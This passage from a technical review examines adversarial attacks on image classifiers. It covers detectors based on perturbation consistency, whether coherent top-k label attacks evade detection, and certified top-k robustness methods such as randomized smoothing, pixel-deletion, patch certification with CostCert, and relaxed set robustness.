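Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, test a detector that needs only the top label and its probability. It makes six mild changes to the image: a rotation of two degrees, a little more brightness, a little more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. The score is the average of two numbers:

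- the share of the six changes that leave the label the same
- 1 minus the average change in the top probability

If an attacked photograph keeps the label "turnstone" under four of the six changes, and its top probability moves by 0.1 on average, its score is (0.67 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.78. A low score suggests that an image may have been attacked.

Kalita and Singh report the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one. A value of 0.5 is chance level. They tested 14 CIFAR-10 networks against PGD and compared the detector with a simple check that flags images with a low top probability.

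| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency under six changes | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Low top probability | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The consistency score also beat the gap between the top two logits in every run. The AUROC of 0.02 in the second row means that attacked images almost always had a higher top probability than unaltered ones. A detector that treated high probability as suspicious would therefore score 0.98 at 8/255 and 0.89 at 4/255, better than the consistency score. But it would be useless against DeepFool, which leaves the top two labels almost tied, and an attacker could avoid it by stopping the attack earlier.

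Kalita and Singh also tested four of the networks against attacks that took the detector into account. At 8/255, the most evasive version cut the AUROC to 0.05, but it changed the label on only 9% of images, so most of the images the detector missed kept their labels. A less evasive version is more worrying because it still changed the label on 86% of images and lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.67. Kalita and Singh did not test stronger attacks of this kind and do not claim that the detector is robust.

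The detector is also slow, because it runs the network seven times per image, and it doesn't use the order of the classes below first place. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) uses more of the output. One part measures how much all the class probabilities change when the image is slightly transformed, relative to the change in the network's internal features. The other part uses only those features, which can keep information about the photograph after the label has changed. In Kalita and Singh's tests, a score based on internal features beat the consistency score at every budget, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.94.

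### Is a coherent false list harder to notice?

The developers of ordered top-k attacks argue that a believable list of wrong labels is harder to detect than a jumbled one. In 2023, Paniagua and colleagues imagined a traffic system that gives some vehicles longer green lights. An attacker who wants to delay private cars makes the system rank them as "commercial vehicle, public transit". According to the paper, operators would quickly notice a list that began with "emergency vehicle". In 2025, Paniagua and colleagues added that an attacker who controls all the top predictions evades simple detectors that check whether the top label has changed.

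Neither paper tested a detector. Both measured success rates and perturbation sizes, so the claim is an argument and not a finding.

The argument has some weak points. Every ordered attack changes the top label, so a detector that could recognise a changed top label would catch the attack regardless of how the other labels were ranked. In the traffic example, ranking "emergency vehicle" first is what looks suspicious. An ordinary targeted attack could put "commercial vehicle" first and attract just as little attention.

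The claim is more plausible if a detector or a person checks whether the top labels belong together. But rankings for harmless images can fail that check too, as the toy poodle's did with "seat belt" in fifth place. A strict check would flag many such images, and a lenient one would miss many attacks, whether or not they target an ordered list of labels.

The ordered attacks in the experiments also used random targets, so their lists should look suspicious. For the redshank image, the 2025 list began with "mask, analog clock, slide rule, Siberian husky".

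A test like that of Roth and colleagues doesn't check whether the labels make sense together, so coherence alone wouldn't obviously protect an attacker from it. An ordered list could even be easier to detect this way, because noise might reorder targets whose scores are close. To find out, researchers would have to run the same detector on coherent lists, random lists and ordinary targeted attacks with the same perturbation budget, including attacks designed to evade the detector.

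## Can a classifier guarantee that the correct label stays among the first k?

A robustness certificate is a proof, computed for one image at a time, that no perturbation within a stated budget can change the classifier's answer, including perturbations from attacks that nobody has invented yet. Certificates therefore give a lower limit on robustness, while accuracy under the strongest known attacks gives only an upper limit.

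*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes certificates as sound but not complete. A successful proof means the prediction is stable within the budget, but an image may still be safe when the proof fails. A classifier's true robust accuracy therefore lies between its certified accuracy (the share of images with a correct and provably stable answer) and its accuracy under attack.

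Most certificates guarantee only that the correct label stays first. A top-k certificate guarantees that it stays among the first k, which rules out every untargeted, unordered top-k attack within the perturbation budget.

### Counting labels on noisy copies

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the first top-k certificate for L2 perturbations. They used randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and counts how often the classifier gives each label. The smoothed classifier ranks the labels by these counts.

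A small perturbation can change the counts only a little, because most noisy copies of the altered image could equally well have come from the original. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the correct label has a share p of the copies. Whatever the network, a perturbation with an L2 norm of R can't lower that share below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Replacing the minus sign with a plus gives the highest share that a rival label, or a group of rivals, can reach.

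The correct label leaves the first k places only if k rivals overtake it. Each noisy copy has only one label, so the rivals compete for the same copies. The certificate takes the k strongest rivals and, for each t from 1 to k, adds up the shares of the t weakest among them to get q_t. The correct label is safe if, for at least one t,

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) > Φ(Φ⁻¹(q_t) + R/σ) / t

If all k rivals had at least as large a share as the correct label, those t rivals would together have at least t times its share, which the inequality rules out.

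Suppose σ is 0.5 and the noisy copies of the redshank photograph split into 50% redshank, 25% turnstone, 20% dowitcher, 4% crane and 1% mask. The certified radii are

| Redshank stays in | Certified L2 radius |
|---|---|
| first place | 0.17 |
| the first two places | 0.24 |
| the first three places | 0.44 |

At a radius of 0.24, redshank's share could fall to about 32%, while turnstone and dowitcher together could reach about 64%, or 32% each. Any smaller perturbation leaves at least one of them behind redshank. To push redshank out of the first three places, an attack would also have to raise the share of crane or mask, which started with very few copies.

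In practice, the shares are estimates. Jia and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image, then used a lower bound on the correct label's share and upper bounds on the other labels' shares, with 99.9% confidence that all the bounds hold. They also proved that Gaussian smoothing can't certify a larger radius without further assumptions about the classifier.

With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a σ of 0.5 and perturbations smaller than 0.5, certified accuracy was 46.6% for k = 1, 57.8% for k = 3 and 62.8% for k = 5. The gaps between these figures were similar without an attack. Much of the gain from a longer list is therefore the ordinary advantage of top-5 over top-1 accuracy.

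The main drawback of smoothing is its computing time. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with up to 100,000 copies of each, takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026). Recent work has mostly tried to make smoothing faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast, using a linear approximation of the network around each image.

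Zargarbashi and colleagues needed 2,000 copies to certify first place on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, with a certified accuracy of 56.1%. Their faster check needs 51 copies but gives a weaker guarantee. It may approve images whose label an attack has changed, as long as this happens on at most 5% of images on average. Because this limit is an average, it offers little protection to any particular image or class.

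### When the attacker changes a few pixels

An L2 certificate is weak against an attacker who completely changes a few pixels. Jia, Wang and colleagues replaced the noise with random deletion in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020; conference version 2022). They kept 1,000 randomly chosen pixels in each copy of an ImageNet photograph and blanked out the rest.

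A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, so five changed pixels appear in at most 9.6% of the copies. The attacker controls the labels of those copies and no others. If a is the share of copies that contain a changed pixel, the condition becomes

p − a > (q_t + a) / t

With the same shares as before, this would keep redshank in first place however any six pixels were changed, and in the first three places however any 14 were changed.

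On ImageNet, as the number of changed pixels rose from one to five, certified top-3 accuracy fell from 74.0% to 69.2% and certified top-1 accuracy fell from 63.4% to 60.8%. Converting the earlier L2 certificate into a limit on changed pixels gave a certified top-3 accuracy of only 9.0% for five pixels.

### When the attacker controls a patch

A sticker on an object changes far more than five pixels, but they are all in one place. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, assume that the attacker can put anything inside one square region anywhere in the image. They cite patches that pushed the correct product to second place on the shopping site Taobao and out of the top two on JD.com.

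CostCert shows the classifier one vertical strip of the image at a time, 19 pixels wide, and hides the rest. The classifier votes for one label per strip, and the 224 votes determine the ranking. A patch can affect only the votes from strips it overlaps. A patch 32 pixels wide, which covers 2% of the image, overlaps at most 50 strips.

In an example from the paper, 17 strips give nine votes to panda, four to dog and four to cat. The patch covers three strips that voted for panda, leaving it with six votes that the attacker can't change. Panda stays in the first two, because dog and cat each need two more votes to tie with it, or four in total, and the attacker controls only three. Earlier methods couldn't guarantee this because they compared panda with one rival at a time. Dog could gain three votes and reach seven, and so could cat, but the two results count the same three votes twice.

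CostCert makes the same calculation for every possible position of the patch:

- Remove the votes of all strips that the patch overlaps.
- Count the labels that already have at least as many remaining votes as the correct label.
- Find the fewest extra votes that would bring enough further rivals level to push the correct label out of the first k.
- Certify the image only if this number is always larger than the number of strips the attacker can control.

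The guarantee doesn't use random sampling, so it holds with certainty for the tested patch size. The table compares CostCert with PatchGuard, an earlier method, on ImageNet. Both used the same vision transformer, and the patch covered 2% of the image.

| Method | Top-5 accuracy, unaltered images | Certified, k = 1 | Certified, k = 3 | Certified, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | 85.1% | 43.5% | 57.1% | 62.2% |
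| CostCert | 87.7% | 41.0% | 59.4% | 66.4% |

PatchGuard is better than CostCert at keeping the correct label first because it also discards some suspicious votes, which slightly lowers its ordinary accuracy. CostCert's advantage grows with k and with the size of the patch. Against a patch 96 pixels wide, covering about 18% of the image, PatchGuard certified no images for k = 5 or k = 10, while CostCert certified between 29.9% and 57.3%, depending on k and the image collection.

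For 2,365 ImageNet photographs, all 224 strips voted for the correct label. The large patch controls up to 114 votes, which leaves the correct label with at least 110. One rival with all 114 votes could overtake it, but two rivals sharing those votes could not both overtake it, so CostCert certifies k = 2. PatchGuard counts the 114 votes in full for each of the 999 rivals, so it guarantees only that the correct label is among all 1,000.

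The vote analysis took 1,048 seconds for the whole ImageNet validation set, or about 0.02 seconds per image, in addition to classifying the strips.

A defender who cares only about first place may do better with PatchCleanser, which covers parts of the image with masks and checks whether the label changes. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trained two networks on masked images, which raised PatchCleanser's certified accuracy from 1.7% to 53.5% for one and from 4.8% to 60.0% for the other. On images from the same traffic-sign collection, with the same patch size, CostCert certified 30.1% for first place and 66.8% for k = 5. PatchCleanser needs 666 classifications per image. According to Zhou and colleagues, it also can't certify lower places, because its proof requires the classifier to give every masked copy the correct label.

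### A stable set instead of a stable label

Jia et al. and Zhou et al. measure whether the correct label stays among the first k, which they can check because test images come with labels. The correct label is unknown once a classifier is deployed, so Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, ask for a guarantee about the set of top labels, whichever of them is correct.

The obvious guarantee is that the same k labels fill the first k places under any allowed perturbation. This can be harder to achieve than keeping the top label in first place. With k = 2, for example, the second and third labels may be almost tied even when the first is far ahead. Leino and Fredrikson's relaxed version requires the set of top k labels to stay the same for at least one k up to a limit K.

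In the original redshank example, the logits are 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0. If no allowed perturbation can change the difference between two logits by more than 1.5, turnstone could overtake redshank, and dowitcher could overtake turnstone, so neither the first label nor the set of the first two is stable. But crane trails dowitcher by 2 and can't enter the first three. The classifier can therefore guarantee the set "redshank, turnstone, dowitcher", but not which of the three would come first under attack.

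The limit on how much the logits can change is calculated from the network's weights by multiplying together a bound for each layer, so the check takes little more computation than an ordinary classification. The bound may be loose, in which case the classifier rejects images that are actually stable.

Relaxed robustness suits classes that overlap. EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, gives each image one of ten labels, but an image labelled "highway" may show a road through farmland. A network trained for standard robustness rejected 39% of the highway images, and one trained for relaxed robustness with K = 3 certified 72% of those. At an L2 radius of 0.141, the results for all classes were

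| Images | Guarantee | Certified accuracy | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | first label | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | set of up to three | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | first label | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | set of up to five | 36.0% | 56.2% |

Part of the improvement comes from the easier test, since the correct label may be anywhere in the certified set. A set is of little use if it mixes harmless and dangerous classes. Leino and Fredrikson therefore define affinity robustness, which accepts a set only if its labels belong to a group that the developer has approved. Certified accuracy on EuroSAT was 79.8% when labels could share a set only with "highway" and "river".

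*MultiGuard* (2022) covers photographs that have several correct labels and certifies how many of them stay in the first k. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) lets the length of the list vary and guarantees how often, on average over many images, the list contains the correct label under attack.

### First place, order and budget

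A top-k certificate allows the classifier to rank a wrong label first. In the smoothing example, redshank is guaranteed to stay first up to a radius of 0.17 and in the first three up to 0.44. Between those radii, turnstone may come first without violating the top-3 guarantee. The larger radius therefore doesn't protect a program that acts on the first label.

These certificates don't guarantee the order of the list either. Jia and colleagues named certified top-k ranking as future work in 2019, and no certificate of order for image labels seems to have appeared since. The nearest recent result, *RobustMask* (2025), is for text search. It certifies that changing words in a document ranked below the first K results can't move it into them, but it doesn't certify the order within the first K.

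Leino and Fredrikson's definitions suggest one way to certify order. If the first label, the first two labels and the first three labels each form a stable set, the order of those three labels can't change. In the redshank example, this would require a perturbation budget small enough that no difference between logits could change by 1 or more. A list of 20 labels would need 20 such gaps, and the smallest would limit the budget the certificate could cover.

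Certified budgets are often smaller than those attackers use. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the common L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of up to about 12.2. A certified L2 radius of 0.5 fully covers an L∞ budget of only about a third of 1/255. Outside vision, *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certified radii of 0.05 and 0.15 against attacks whose L2 norm could reach 0.19 to 0.26.

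The comparison is closer for attacks that minimise the L2 norm. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations for the easiest ImageNet targets had an average L2 norm of 0.32, so a guarantee within a radius of 0.5 would exclude some perturbations that fool undefended networks.

### Training against attacks on ranks

Adversarial training could in principle use images from an attack that pushes the correct label down the ranking. The closest recent example, *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026), protects search results instead of class labels. It trains networks that recognise a place by finding similar photographs of it. Such a network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called a descriptor, and ranks other photographs by how close their descriptors are to its own.

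If training only requires an attacked photograph to stay closer to the right place than to wrong ones, the network can rearrange all its descriptors. After three passes through the training data, this method had reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs by 7 to 10 percentage points. The anchored method also pulls the attacked photograph's descriptor towards the one the original network gave the unaltered photograph, and it reduced accuracy by only 1 to 2 points.

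For class labels, *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) comes closest. It trained CLIP on PGD images with one label each, then attacked it on photographs with several correct labels and measured how many of those labels stayed in the top three. Its method did better than the other adversarially trained versions of CLIP at all three attack strengths. But the test covers only the top three labels and ignores their order, so it doesn't show whether such training would stop an attack that specifies a longer list of top labels.
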